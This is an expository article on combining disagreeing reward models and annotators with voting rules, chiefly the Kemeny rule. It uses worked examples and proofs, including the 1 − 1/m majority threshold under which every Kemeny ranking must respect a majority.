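# Kemeny rankings and majority guarantees for combining AI preference models that disagree

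## Rankings, majorities and what an aggregation guarantee says

Preference aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same options into one. Developers of AI language models face it when they compare possible responses to a prompt, because the people and programs that judge those responses often rank them differently. Voting theory, also known as social choice theory, has dealt with the same task for election candidates since the eighteenth century. One method from that field, the Kemeny rule, returns the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Mathematicians have exact results about this rule, including how many voters must agree on something before the result has to reflect it.

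### From comparisons to reward models

The raw material is usually a comparison. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. From many such marks developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response x a score r(x). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers x to y depends only on the gap between the two scores:

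$$P(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with an equal score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The finished reward model can score responses that no annotator saw. Developers use it to pick the best of several drafts or to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

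*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. The last assumption matters because annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements in two public datasets. Preferences diverged on about 39% of response pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers then coded samples of these disagreements by hand. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the rest were due to taste or to prompts that allowed two readings.

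Some of the disagreement also arises because people judge inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own judgements after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the question is subtle (how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user), but if people often differ from their own earlier judgements, we should expect some disagreement between two people.

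Reward models disagree too, even when trained on identical data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, then trained each on the same preferences. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models rank 7,350 words and phrases as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55. Kendall's measure is the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders, so on average two models put somewhat more than a fifth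 of all pairs in opposite orders.

### Why not just average the scores?

Averaging the scores of several reward models can let one model outweigh the majority. Suppose two models score response x at 0.6 and response y at 0.5, while a third scores x at 1 and y at 6. The average favours y by a wide margin, although two of the three models prefer x. The third model may have detected something important, or it may just use a wider scale, since Bradley–Terry training does not put separately trained models on the same scale. *EvoLM* (2026) tested several ways of combining five small AI judges and found that averaging across differently calibrated judges destroyed the rank order. Eisenstein and colleagues point out another problem, which affects taking the median or minimum score. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its fit to the data unchanged, so the raw score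 levels of two models need not be comparable.

Rankings avoid both problems, since shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the order. But a ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another. Combining rankings is a problem in voting theory, and some developers already use methods from that field. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings with several voting rules, including the Kemeny rule.

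Halpern and colleagues argue that a single reward model also aggregates preferences, whether or not anyone chose a rule for it, because training on comparisons from people who really disagree has to resolve their conflicts somehow.

### Shares, margins and a panel of seven

A *candidate* is one of the m responses being compared, usually responses to the same prompt. A *voter* is any source of a ranking, whether a human annotator, a reward model, an AI judge or a written principle. The N voters together form the *panel*, and the list of their rankings is the *profile*. The theory assumes that every voter ranks all m candidates without ties. Human panels of a useful size exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released a dataset in which at least ten annotators judged the same responses for more than 2,500 prompts.

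For two candidates x and y, the *share* w(x,y) is the fraction of voters who rank x above y. The notation follows *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. With N voters, the margin equals N(2w(x,y) − 1). If it is positive, x beats y by majority. An odd number of voters rules out ties.

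Now take seven reward models and four responses, A, B, C and D:

- three models rank A > B > C > D
- two models rank B > C > D > A
- two models rank C > A > B > D

The margin of A over B is the number of models that rank A higher minus the number that rank B higher. Five models (the first three and the last two) rank A higher and two rank B higher, so the margin is 3. The same calculation gives the margins for the other five pairs.

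| Pair | Voters for | Voters against | Share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| B over C | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| C over A | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 |
| A over D | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| B over D | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 7 |
| C over D | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 7 |

In the first three rows, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking can agree with all three. This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle. It arises even though each of the seven models is consistent, because a different set of models makes up each majority.

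A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that beats every other candidate by majority. There is none here, since A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B, but the majorities do place D last. The *Smith set* generalizes this idea, and is the smallest non-empty set of candidates each of which beats every candidate outside it. Such a set always exists, because the set of all candidates trivially meets the condition. It is also unique. If two sets met the condition and neither contained the other, some x in only the first and some y in only the second would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

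In the seven-model profile, C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, so any set that meets the condition and contains one of these three must contain them all. A set containing D must also contain all three, so the Smith set is {A, B, C}. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the Condorcet winner and the Smith set to AI responses. They require a training method to produce the Condorcet winner where one exists and otherwise to stay inside the Smith set.

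### How often do cycles happen?

A reward model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each response one number, and no numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that, if at least three voters draw their rankings at random from a certain family of distributions, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the candidates approaches 1 exponentially fast as m grows.

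That result needs many candidates, and it needs voters who behave like the random draws in the model. With three voters, three candidates and all rankings equally probable, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle, which is under 6%. (All 12 have the form that Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use as their example, where each person's ranking is a rotation of the others'.)

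Real evaluation data contain cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated language models as the candidates and measures such as accuracy and running time as the voters, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. A subject counted if any combination of three of the six measures produced at least one cycle, so the figure shows that cycles exist in such data but not how often they occur. It is also weak evidence about panels of annotators. A single language model that makes the same comparisons repeatedly can also produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains this as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent.

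### What a quantified guarantee looks like

Any ranking of A, B and C goes against at least one majority, and voting rules differ in which one. Counting first places puts A on top, with three to two each for B and C. The Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point each time a model ranks it above another candidate, gives B 14 points, A and C 13 each, and D 2. So B finishes first although five of the seven models rank A above B. The Kemeny rule returns A > B > C > D, which goes against only the narrowest majority, for C over A.

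A guarantee therefore has to name its rule. The general form is this: for a given rule and m candidates, if at least a stated share of the voters agree on something, then a stated outcome follows in every profile that meets the condition, however the remaining voters rank the candidates. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, prove a clean example for the Kemeny rule:

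$$w(x,y) > 1-\frac{1}{m} \;\Longrightarrow\; x \text{ is above } y \text{ in every Kemeny ranking.}$$

The phrase "every Kemeny ranking" is needed because several rankings can tie for the fewest disagreements. The threshold is 0.5 with two candidates, which is ordinary majority rule, and rises to 0.75 with four, 0.9 with ten and 0.95 with twenty.

For the seven models, the theorem forces B and C above D, since both shares are 1. It does not apply to A and B, because only 5/7 of the models (about 0.71) prefer A, and the threshold for m = 4 is 0.75. A sixth model preferring A would have been enough. A share below the threshold means only that this theorem does not decide the pair's order, and the Kemeny ranking still puts A above B.

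A guarantee holds in every profile, so no dataset can overturn it. Experimental results are more limited. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the Kemeny rule agreed with human rankings more closely and more steadily than the other methods tested, but this finding concerns particular models and questions, and another dataset could reverse it. A single profile is enough to refute a proposed guarantee. For example, A and B above show that a share of 5/7 does not always secure the higher place under the Borda rule.

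### Respecting the voters and being right

One might want two different things from such a theorem. The first is that the result respects these voters, so that given these seven rankings, B must come out above D. The proof uses only the profile of rankings, so the guarantee holds whether the seven models are excellent judges, all overrate long answers, or include six copies of the seventh.

The second is that the result is right about the world, either because B really is the better response or because a wider population would also rank it above D. The theorem does not establish this without further assumptions about where the voters come from.

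Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make a related distinction between two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things and the aim is a compromise. In the second, there is a correct outcome, each vote is a noisy perception of it, and the aim is to infer it. Ge and colleagues think the first view often suits AI alignment better, because people can differ over values without anyone being mistaken. The second seems more natural for a question of fact or a piece of code.

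On the second view a margin becomes evidence, and one can work out how much. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out the simplest case, with two candidates and independent voters who each identify the better one with the same probability p, greater than one half. If either order was equally probable beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\text{margin}}$$

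When five models rank A above B and two rank B above A, the margin is 3. The odds in favour of A are about 12.7 to 1 if p = 0.7 and about 3.4 to 1 if p = 0.6. Both figures assume that the models err independently. If the five models share a base model and always order this pair alike, they count as only one vote against two, which favours B. Adding more models of the same kind does not help, because *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the biased answer.

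Independence matters because without it every voting rule is the best estimator of the truth under some noise model, as Conitzer and Sandholm prove. For any rule, their proof uses a noise model that gives zero probability to every profile on which the rule would be wrong. Saying that a rule gives the most probable answer therefore means little until someone defends the noise model behind it.

A majority among seven voters may not reflect the view of a wider population. If the seven were people drawn at random from a population split evenly between A and B, at least five would still favour A about 23% of the time, so a majority of that size is weak evidence about the population. All seven would favour A less than 1% of the time. Real annotators are seldom a random sample of users, and seven reward models are not a sample of people at all. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, the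 models' average correlation with a ranking built from internet users' votes was 0.29, about half their correlation with one another. Those internet users were not a representative sample either, but the gap is large enough that agreement among reward models should not be taken for agreement with the public.

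## How the Kemeny rule chooses a ranking

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959 for experts who have ranked the same options and want a consensus. It uses a measure of how far apart two rankings are and selects a ranking whose total distance from the experts' rankings is as small as possible.

### Counting disagreements

The measure is the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, A > B > C > D and C > A > B > D disagree about A and C and about B and C, but agree about the other four pairs, so their distance is 2. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Here C has to move past B and then past A. (The Kendall correlation mentioned earlier is the same count on another scale.)

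The cost of a ranking r is its total distance from the voters' rankings v₁, …, v_N:

$$K(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(r,v_i)$$

A *Kemeny ranking*, or median, is a ranking with the lowest cost.

In the profile of seven reward models, A > B > C > D has distance 0 from the three models that submitted it, 3 from the two that rank B > C > D > A, and 2 from the two that rank C > A > B > D. Its total distance is 0 + 6 + 4 = 10. Each model makes six pairwise judgements, so this ranking contradicts 10 of the 42. Every other ranking has a higher total. The table gives the totals for the six rankings that put D last, and the other 18 all have totals of at least 15.

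| Ranking | Cost | Majorities it goes against, with margins |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 10 | C over A (1) |
| B > C > A > D | 12 | A over B (3) |
| C > A > B > D | 12 | B over C (3) |
| A > C > B > D | 13 | C over A (1), B over C (3) |
| B > A > C > D | 13 | A over B (3), C over A (1) |
| C > B > A > D | 15 | A over B (3), B over C (3) |

Each cost is 9 plus the margins in the last column. A ranking that agreed with the majority on every pair would contradict only the judgements of the outvoted models, of which there are 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 9. No ranking can do this because the majorities form a cycle, and each majority that a ranking contradicts adds its margin to the cost.

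The Kemeny rule can also be described as deleting arrows from a graph. The graph has an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the margin. If we delete enough arrows to break every cycle, some ranking agrees with all the arrows that remain. Conversely, deleting the arrows that a ranking disagrees with always breaks every cycle, because the remaining arrows all point down the ranking. A Kemeny ranking therefore comes from deleting the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle. In the seven-model profile, that set is the single arrow from C to A.

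The Kemeny rule minimizes the total weight of the deleted arrows, so it does not always delete the weakest ones. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, describes Condorcet's older proposal to drop the weakest majorities one after another until no cycle is left. This works for three candidates but can fail to give a complete ranking for more. Suppose that, in a panel of 19 voters, A beats B by 5, B beats C and D by 5 each, C and D beat A by 3 each, and C beats D by 1. Condorcet's procedure deletes C over D, C over A and D over A, with a total weight of 7. The remaining arrows put A above B and B above both C and D, but they leave C and D unordered. The Kemeny rule deletes only the arrow from A to B, which weighs 5, and returns B > C > D > A, with A last instead of first.

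With four candidates, one can try all 24 rankings. The general problem is NP-hard, as Phung and Hamel (2025) note in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, but many facts about the answer follow from the majorities without any search.

### The adjacent swap

Suppose the candidates are divided into two groups, X and Y, and every member of X beats every member of Y by majority. Then every Kemeny ranking puts all of X above all of Y. This is the *extended Condorcet criterion*.

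To prove it, assume that some Kemeny ranking r puts a member of Y above a member of X. Read down the list from the first to the second. At some point the list must pass from Y to X, so there is a member y of Y directly above a member x of X. Now exchange these two neighbours and call the new ranking r′. No other pair changes its order, since every other candidate stays above both or below both. The voters who rank x above y each gain one agreement and the voters who rank y above x each lose one, so

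$$K(r')=K(r)-\text{margin}(x,y)$$

The margin is positive because x beats y. So r′ costs less than r, which contradicts the assumption that r is a Kemeny ranking.

The two groups must together include all the candidates. In the seven-model profile, C beats A, yet the Kemeny ranking puts A above C. The proof does not apply to the groups {C} and {A} because B is ranked between A and C, so there is no adjacent pair to exchange. If the candidates divide into more than two groups, each of which beats all the later ones, the same argument applies at every boundary.

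Several better-known criteria are special cases:

- If X contains only a Condorcet winner, that candidate comes first in every Kemeny ranking.
- If Y contains only a candidate that loses to every other, that candidate comes last.
- If X is the Smith set, its members take the top places. This is the Smith criterion.
- If the majorities themselves form a ranking, a boundary runs between every two neighbours, and that ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. This is pairwise majority consistency.

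In the seven-model profile, the Smith set is {A, B, C}, so D must be last, and only the six rankings in the table could be the Kemeny ranking.

In practice, the criterion can settle much of a ranking. Truchon applied it to the judges' rankings from the women's short programme at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where majorities alone fixed the exact places of 18 of the 27 skaters. The other nine were in two cycles, one covering places 6 to 11 and the other places 20 to 22. Across 30 Olympic competitions, Truchon found 19 cycles, some of which included tied pairs. Most were in the middle of the field, and they prevented a Condorcet winner in only two competitions, where two skaters tied for that position. But skating judges share a rulebook, so annotators with different tastes may well produce cycles nearer the top.

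The swap argument uses nothing about the voters except their margins. In fact the whole rule depends only on the margins, because

$$K(r)=\frac{1}{2}\left(N\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2}-\sum_{x\text{ above }y\text{ in }r}\text{margin}(x,y)\right)$$

The six margins for A > B > C > D are 3, −1, 3, 3, 7 and 7. They add up to 22, and (42 − 22)/2 is 10, as before. Two panels with the same margins always have the same Kemeny rankings, even if no voter in one panel ranks the candidates like any voter in the other.

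*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) gives a construction that shows how little the margins constrain the rankings behind them. One voter ranks A > B > C > D and another ranks D > C > A > B. Their rankings cancel out on every pair except A and B, where A leads by 2. Adding such pairs of voters to a single starting voter can produce any table of odd margins, including the one for the 19 voters above.

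### Ties and multiple Kemeny rankings

With an even number of voters, some pairs of candidates may tie. The extended Condorcet criterion still holds as long as every member of X strictly beats every member of Y. If two tied candidates are neighbours in a Kemeny ranking, swapping them does not change the ranking's total disagreement with the voters, so the result is also a Kemeny ranking. A candidate that beats or ties every other can move to the top by swapping places with each candidate above it in turn, and none of these swaps increases the total disagreement. It therefore comes first in at least one Kemeny ranking, though perhaps not in all of them.

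Even with only two judges, the Kemeny rule can leave an option's position open. If one judge ranks A > B > C and the other ranks B > C > A, they agree that B is above C, but A ties with both. The rankings A > B > C, B > A > C and B > C > A each have two pairwise disagreements with the judges in total, which is the minimum, so A can come first, second or last.

An odd number of voters rules out tied pairs but doesn't guarantee a single Kemeny ranking. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The majorities form a cycle in which every margin is 1, so deleting any one arrow gives the same cost, and each voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking with cost 4. In the skating example, the cycle of six has four best orders and the cycle of three has two. Any best order of one group can be combined with any best order of the other, so there are eight Kemeny rankings.

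When there are several Kemeny rankings, Truchon proposes averaging each candidate's position over them, but only if the result agrees with at least one of them. The average can fail this test, as it does for the skaters labelled T, U and V. Their Kemeny orders are U > T > V and T > V > U, so the average positions are 1.5 for T, 2 for U and 2.5 for V, which gives T > U > V. But majorities of the judges ranked U above T and V above U, so this order goes against two majorities, while each Kemeny order goes against one. When averaging fails, Truchon suggests choosing one of the Kemeny rankings at random or taking the one closest to the result of another rule. For a guarantee, it is safest to rely only on what holds in every Kemeny ranking.

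### When more than half the voters submit the same ranking

If more than half the voters submit the same ranking r, then r is the only Kemeny ranking. This follows from pairwise majority consistency, since those voters form a majority on every pair. A direct proof also shows how far the alternatives fall behind. Let k voters submit r, and let s be any other ranking. Replacing r by s adds d(r,s) to the distance from each of the k voters. By the triangle inequality, it brings each of the others closer by d(r,s) at most. Hence

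$$K(s)\ge K(r)+(2k-N)\,d(r,s)$$

and 2k − N is positive.

The remaining voters have no influence. Suppose four of seven reward models rank A > B > C > D and the other three rank B > C > D > A. The Kemeny ranking is A > B > C > D, although three models consider A the worst response, and it would be the same whatever rankings those three submitted. Under the Borda rule, B would win with 17 points, ahead of A with 12, C with 10 and D with 3. All seven models rank B first or second.

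Whether this is a fault depends on what the panel is for. If the panel is meant to identify the correct piece of code, following four models against three is reasonable as long as the four err independently. If the voters are people with different values, 51% of them can decide every position in the ranking, leaving the other 49% with no influence. The problem is worse if the panel includes four near-copies of one model, because that model decides the whole ranking.

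Kemeny also considered a *mean* ranking, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances, and left the choice between mean and median open. Squaring gives more weight to voters who are far from the result. In the example with four models against three, the mean is B > A > C > D, at distance 1 from the four and 2 from the three. Its sum of squared distances is 4 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 16, compared with 27 for A > B > C > D. The mean is closer to the minority's ranking, but it puts A second even though A is a Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick prefer the median because, unlike the mean, it always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

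### The argument from axioms

The two classical arguments for the rule correspond to the two views of voting described earlier, compromise and truth-seeking. Young notes in *Optimal Group Decisions* that both lead to the same method under suitable conditions.

Young and Levenglick argue from properties that a fair rule should have. They allow a rule to return several tied rankings, and they prove that the Kemeny rule is the only one with these three properties:

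- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all candidates alike, so renaming them only renames them in the result.
- *Consistency*, or reinforcement: if two separate panels have some winning rankings in common, then exactly those rankings win when the panels merge.
- *The Condorcet property for neighbours*: if x beats y, no winning ranking has y directly above x. If x and y tie and are neighbours in a winning ranking, swapping them gives another winning ranking.

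We used the adjacent swap to show that the Kemeny rule has the last property. The rule is consistent because a ranking's disagreements with two panels add up, so a ranking that minimizes disagreement with each panel also minimizes it with the merged panel. The Borda rule is neutral and consistent too, but it can violate majorities.

The harder part is to show that no other rule qualifies. The proof first shows that the outcome can depend only on the margins. Take two panels, P and Q, with the same margins, and a third panel, R, with exactly the opposite margins. When P merges with R, every pair ties, so the Condorcet property makes every ranking a winner. The same is true when Q merges with R. Consistency then implies that adding Q and R to P leaves P's winners unchanged, and that adding P and R to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both merges produce the same combined panel, so P and Q have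 the same winners. The rest of the proof is geometric. It shows that, in the space of all possible margins, the regions where different rankings win are convex, and that the axioms allow only the boundaries given by the Kemeny rule.

Young and Levenglick also show that only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and a weaker condition, which requires only that a candidate tied with every other can trade places with its neighbours in a winning ranking. These are the Kemeny rule, the same rule with its rankings reversed, and the rule that always returns every ranking. Pareto optimality excludes the last two.

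Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that later authors often replace the theorem's Condorcet property with the weaker requirement that a Condorcet winner come first, which makes the theorem false. For example, a rule that chooses among tied Kemeny rankings using a suitable score based on Borda points would differ from the Kemeny rule, but it would still be neutral and consistent and put every Condorcet winner first.

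Consistency is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to complete rankings. Suppose one panel contains two copies of the seven-model profile, which gives A > B > C > D. A second panel has four models that rank A > C > B > D and three that rank C > A > B > D, which gives A > C > B > D. Both panels put A first, but the merged panel of 21 puts C first, because C beats A by 1, B by 1 and D by 21. This does not violate consistency, since the two panels chose different rankings. Young and Levenglick prove that every rule that respects Condorcet winners has this problem when there are three or more candidates. A developer who cares only about the top response may therefore find the axiom less persuasive than one who needs the whole order.

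### The argument from likelihood

The other argument assumes that there is a correct ranking t and that each voter reports a noisy version of it. Condorcet imagined a voter who compares each pair separately and gets it right with probability p, greater than one half. Such comparisons may contradict each other, so we keep only those sets of answers that form a ranking. The probability that a voter reports ranking v is then

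$$P(v\mid t)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(v,t)}}{Z},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is the *Mallows model*. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it does not depend on t because the number of rankings at each distance is the same whichever ranking is correct. If the voters' rankings are independent once t is given, we can multiply their probabilities:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_N\mid t)=\frac{\varphi^{K(t)}}{Z^N}$$

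Since φ is less than 1, the probability is highest where K(t) is lowest. The Kemeny rankings are therefore the maximum likelihood estimates of the correct ranking. Truchon credits Young's 1988 paper with correctly applying Condorcet's approach to profiles with cycles.

The most probable ranking need not be very probable. If all 24 rankings of the four responses were equally probable beforehand, the probability of A > B > C > D given the seven-model profile is about 64% when p = 0.7 and about 34% when p = 0.6. The next most probable rankings, B > C > A > D and C > A > B > D, each have 2 more pairwise disagreements with the models, so each is φ² times as probable as A > B > C > D, where φ² is 0.18 when p = 0.7 and 0.44 when p = 0.6.

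The model also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If we drop that assumption but keep independence, the best estimate minimizes the sum of the voters' distances, each weighted by log(p/(1 − p)). A voter with p = 0.9 would then count about 5.4 times as much as one with p = 0.6. Setting these weights requires knowing each voter's accuracy, whereas an ordinary Kemeny ranking treats all voters as equally accurate.

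Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Conitzer and Sandholm's result implies that without it, the likelihood argument gives no special reason to choose Kemeny. Truchon cites a study of 24 Olympic competitions that found strong evidence of a small national bias even among figure skating judges, who assess the same performance under written rules. The reasons to expect shared errors are more obvious for reward models trained on the same data.

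### What the rule gives up

The Kemeny rule violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two. Four of the seven models rank C above A, so C would finish above A if B were not on the list. With B present, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the models puts A above C. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, any rule that always returns a single ranking and satisfies Pareto optimality must violate independence unless one voter dictates the result.

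The Kemeny rule keeps a weaker version, called *local independence*. If all candidates outside a block of neighbours in a Kemeny ranking are discarded, the order within the block is still a Kemeny ranking of those that remain, because an order with fewer pairwise disagreements would also have reduced the disagreements in the full ranking. In A > B > C > D, this protects the order of A and B, of B and C, and of the top three, but not the order of A and C, which are not neighbours. The Borda rule lacks this property. According to Lederer, Young's 1988 characterization of the Kemeny rule rests on a closely related condition.

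Pairwise counts also discard information about position. A voter who ranks x first and y last counts for as much on that pair as one who ranks them 19th and 20th. Phung and Hamel, in their work on majority thresholds, object that voters typically think about a shortlist of favourites and put the rest in a fairly arbitrary order, which is then counted as if it were considered opinion. The objection seems relevant to annotators who have to rank many similar responses. A reward model will also order two poor responses whose scores hardly differ.

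One alternative is the 3-wise Kemeny rule, which also counts how often two rankings disagree about the best of three candidates. A disagreement near the top affects more such triples, so it counts for more. But Phung and Hamel show that a candidate who wins two thirds of the votes against every rival can still miss first place under this rule. The candidate is certain to come first only with three quarters of the votes against each rival, whereas a bare majority against each is enough under the ordinary Kemeny rule.

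## How large a majority settles the order of two responses

In the seven-model profile, the Kemeny ranking puts A above C although four of the seven models prefer C. With an odd number of voters, the Kemeny ranking can overrule a majority only if the two candidates lie on a majority cycle. Suppose x beats y and no chain of majority wins leads from y back to x. Let Y contain y and every candidate reachable from y by a chain of majority wins. Every candidate outside Y, including x, beats every candidate in Y, so by the extended Condorcet criterion the Kemeny ranking puts x above y.

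When there is a cycle, larger majorities can lose too. In the previous section's panel of 19 voters, 12 ranked A above B, and A still finished last. How large must a majority be before no cycle can overturn it?

### A threshold for one pair

The answer is the theorem by Phung and Hamel introduced earlier, by which a share w(x,y) above 1 − 1/m is enough. To prove it, suppose that some Kemeny ranking puts y above x even though a share w of the voters prefer x. Write the ranking as

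$$L > y > Z > x > R$$

where Z contains the k candidates between y and x, and L and R contain the candidates above and below. There are two simple ways to get x above y:

- move y down to just below x, which gives L > Z > x > y > R
- move x up to just above y, which gives L > x > y > Z > R

Let δ(a,b) = 2w(a,b) − 1, the margin of a over b divided by the number of voters. Putting a above b where b was above a saves δ(a,b) disagreements per voter (a negative saving is a cost). Moving y down reverses its order with x and with everything in Z, and moving x up does the same for x, so the savings are

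$$G_{\text{down}}=\delta(x,y)+\sum_{z\in Z}\delta(z,y),\qquad G_{\text{up}}=\delta(x,y)+\sum_{z\in Z}\delta(x,z)$$

Either sum over Z could be very negative, but they can't both be. A voter who ranks x above y must also rank x above z or z above y, since otherwise y would be above z and z above x, which puts y above x. Therefore w(x,z) + w(z,y) ≥ w, and δ(x,z) + δ(z,y) ≥ 2w − 2. Averaging the two savings gives

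$$\frac{G_{\text{down}}+G_{\text{up}}}{2}\;\ge\;(2w-1)-k(1-w)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, at least one of the moves reduces the total disagreement, so the ranking we started from was not a Kemeny ranking. At most m − 2 candidates can lie between y and x. With k = m − 2, the right-hand side is positive exactly when mw > m − 1, that is, when w > 1 − 1/m.

The inequality also shows why the threshold rises with the number of candidates. The margin for x is 2w − 1, and each candidate ranked between the two responses can cancel up to 1 − w of it. With enough candidates in between, even a 90% majority can lose.

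Phung and Hamel's 2023 preprint instead exchanges x and y in one step. This changes the order of each z with both x and y, so each z can increase the disagreement by up to 2(1 − w). The argument therefore gives a higher threshold of 1 − 1/(2m − 2), which is 5/6 for four candidates. The preprint reaches 1 − 1/m by dropping the factor of 2, so its proof does not establish the theorem, although the averaged argument shows that the theorem is true. Phung and Hamel restated the threshold without a proof in a 2024 conference abstract. In 2025 they combined the two moves with adjustable weights in a sharper test that uses a profile's actual margins. Equal weights in that test give 1 − 1/m.

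It may be easier to think in terms of dissenters. The theorem applies when fewer than N/m voters disagree with the majority.

| Candidates | Share must exceed | Most dissenters among 20 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0 |

If a panel has no more voters than there are candidates, N/m is at most 1, so the theorem applies only when the voters are unanimous about a pair, and it guarantees nothing beyond Pareto optimality. This can happen in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues had models choose among 16 responses, and a panel of five such models would have to agree unanimously on a pair for the theorem to apply. With ten annotators and four responses, however, the theorem still applies when two annotators dissent.

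The proof also relies on each voter having a ranking. If one annotator compared x with y and different annotators compared each of them with z, the three shares could vary independently, so the inequality w(x,z) + w(z,y) ≥ w could fail.

### Why the threshold cannot be lower

Four voters are enough to show that 3/4 is the right number for four candidates:

- A > B > C > D
- B > C > D > A
- C > D > A > B
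- D > A > B > C

Three of the four rank D above A, but A > B > C > D is a Kemeny ranking, with 10 disagreements. The pairs A–C and B–D are tied, so each adds two disagreements to any ranking. The other four pairs form the cycle A > B > C > D > A, in which each link holds by three votes to one. Any ranking must reverse at least one link, so these pairs add at least 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 disagreements, and no ranking can have fewer than 10 in total. In the proof's terms, w = 3/4 and k = 2, so the majority for D over A counts for 1/2, and the two candidates in between can cancel exactly 1/2.

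The same pattern works for any number of candidates. With m candidates placed around a circle, each of m voters starts from a different one and ranks them in clockwise order. If a ranking puts x above y, the number of voters who disagree is the number of clockwise steps from x to y. A candidate with j others below it therefore adds at least 1 + 2 + … + j disagreements, because those j candidates are at different distances from it. A ranking in clockwise order achieves this minimum at every position, so it is a Kemeny ranking, even though all but one of the voters rank its last candidate above its first.

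These examples have several Kemeny rankings, but a lower threshold isn't enough even when there is only one. If we combine ten copies of the four-voter profile with one more voter who ranks A > B > C > D, that ranking becomes the only Kemeny ranking by the consistency property, although 30 of the 41 voters (73%) rank D above A. Adding more copies brings the share as close to 3/4 as we like.

Phung and Hamel describe their threshold as asymptotically optimal. They rely on an older construction for even m, in which x can lose to y in every Kemeny ranking at any share up to 1 − 2/m. The rotating profiles show that 1 − 1/m is the exact threshold for every m.

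No other voting rule could offer a lower threshold, because the m links around the circle all have a share of 1 − 1/m and any ranking a rule picks has to go against at least one of them. A cycle in which every link exceeds 1 − 1/m is impossible. Every voter's ranking disagrees with at least one link of any cycle, so a voter agrees with at most k − 1 of the links in a cycle of k candidates. The average share over the links is then at most 1 − 1/k, which is no higher than 1 − 1/m because k is at most m, so at least one link doesn't exceed 1 − 1/m. Economists usually trace this condition to a 1979 paper by Joseph Greenberg.

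Like the Kemeny rule, the Borda rule achieves the best possible threshold. Each voter who prefers x to y gives x at least one point more than y, and each of the others gives y at most m − 1 points more than x. If the share of voters who prefer x is above 1 − 1/m, x gets the higher Borda score. This theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the Kemeny rule to Borda.

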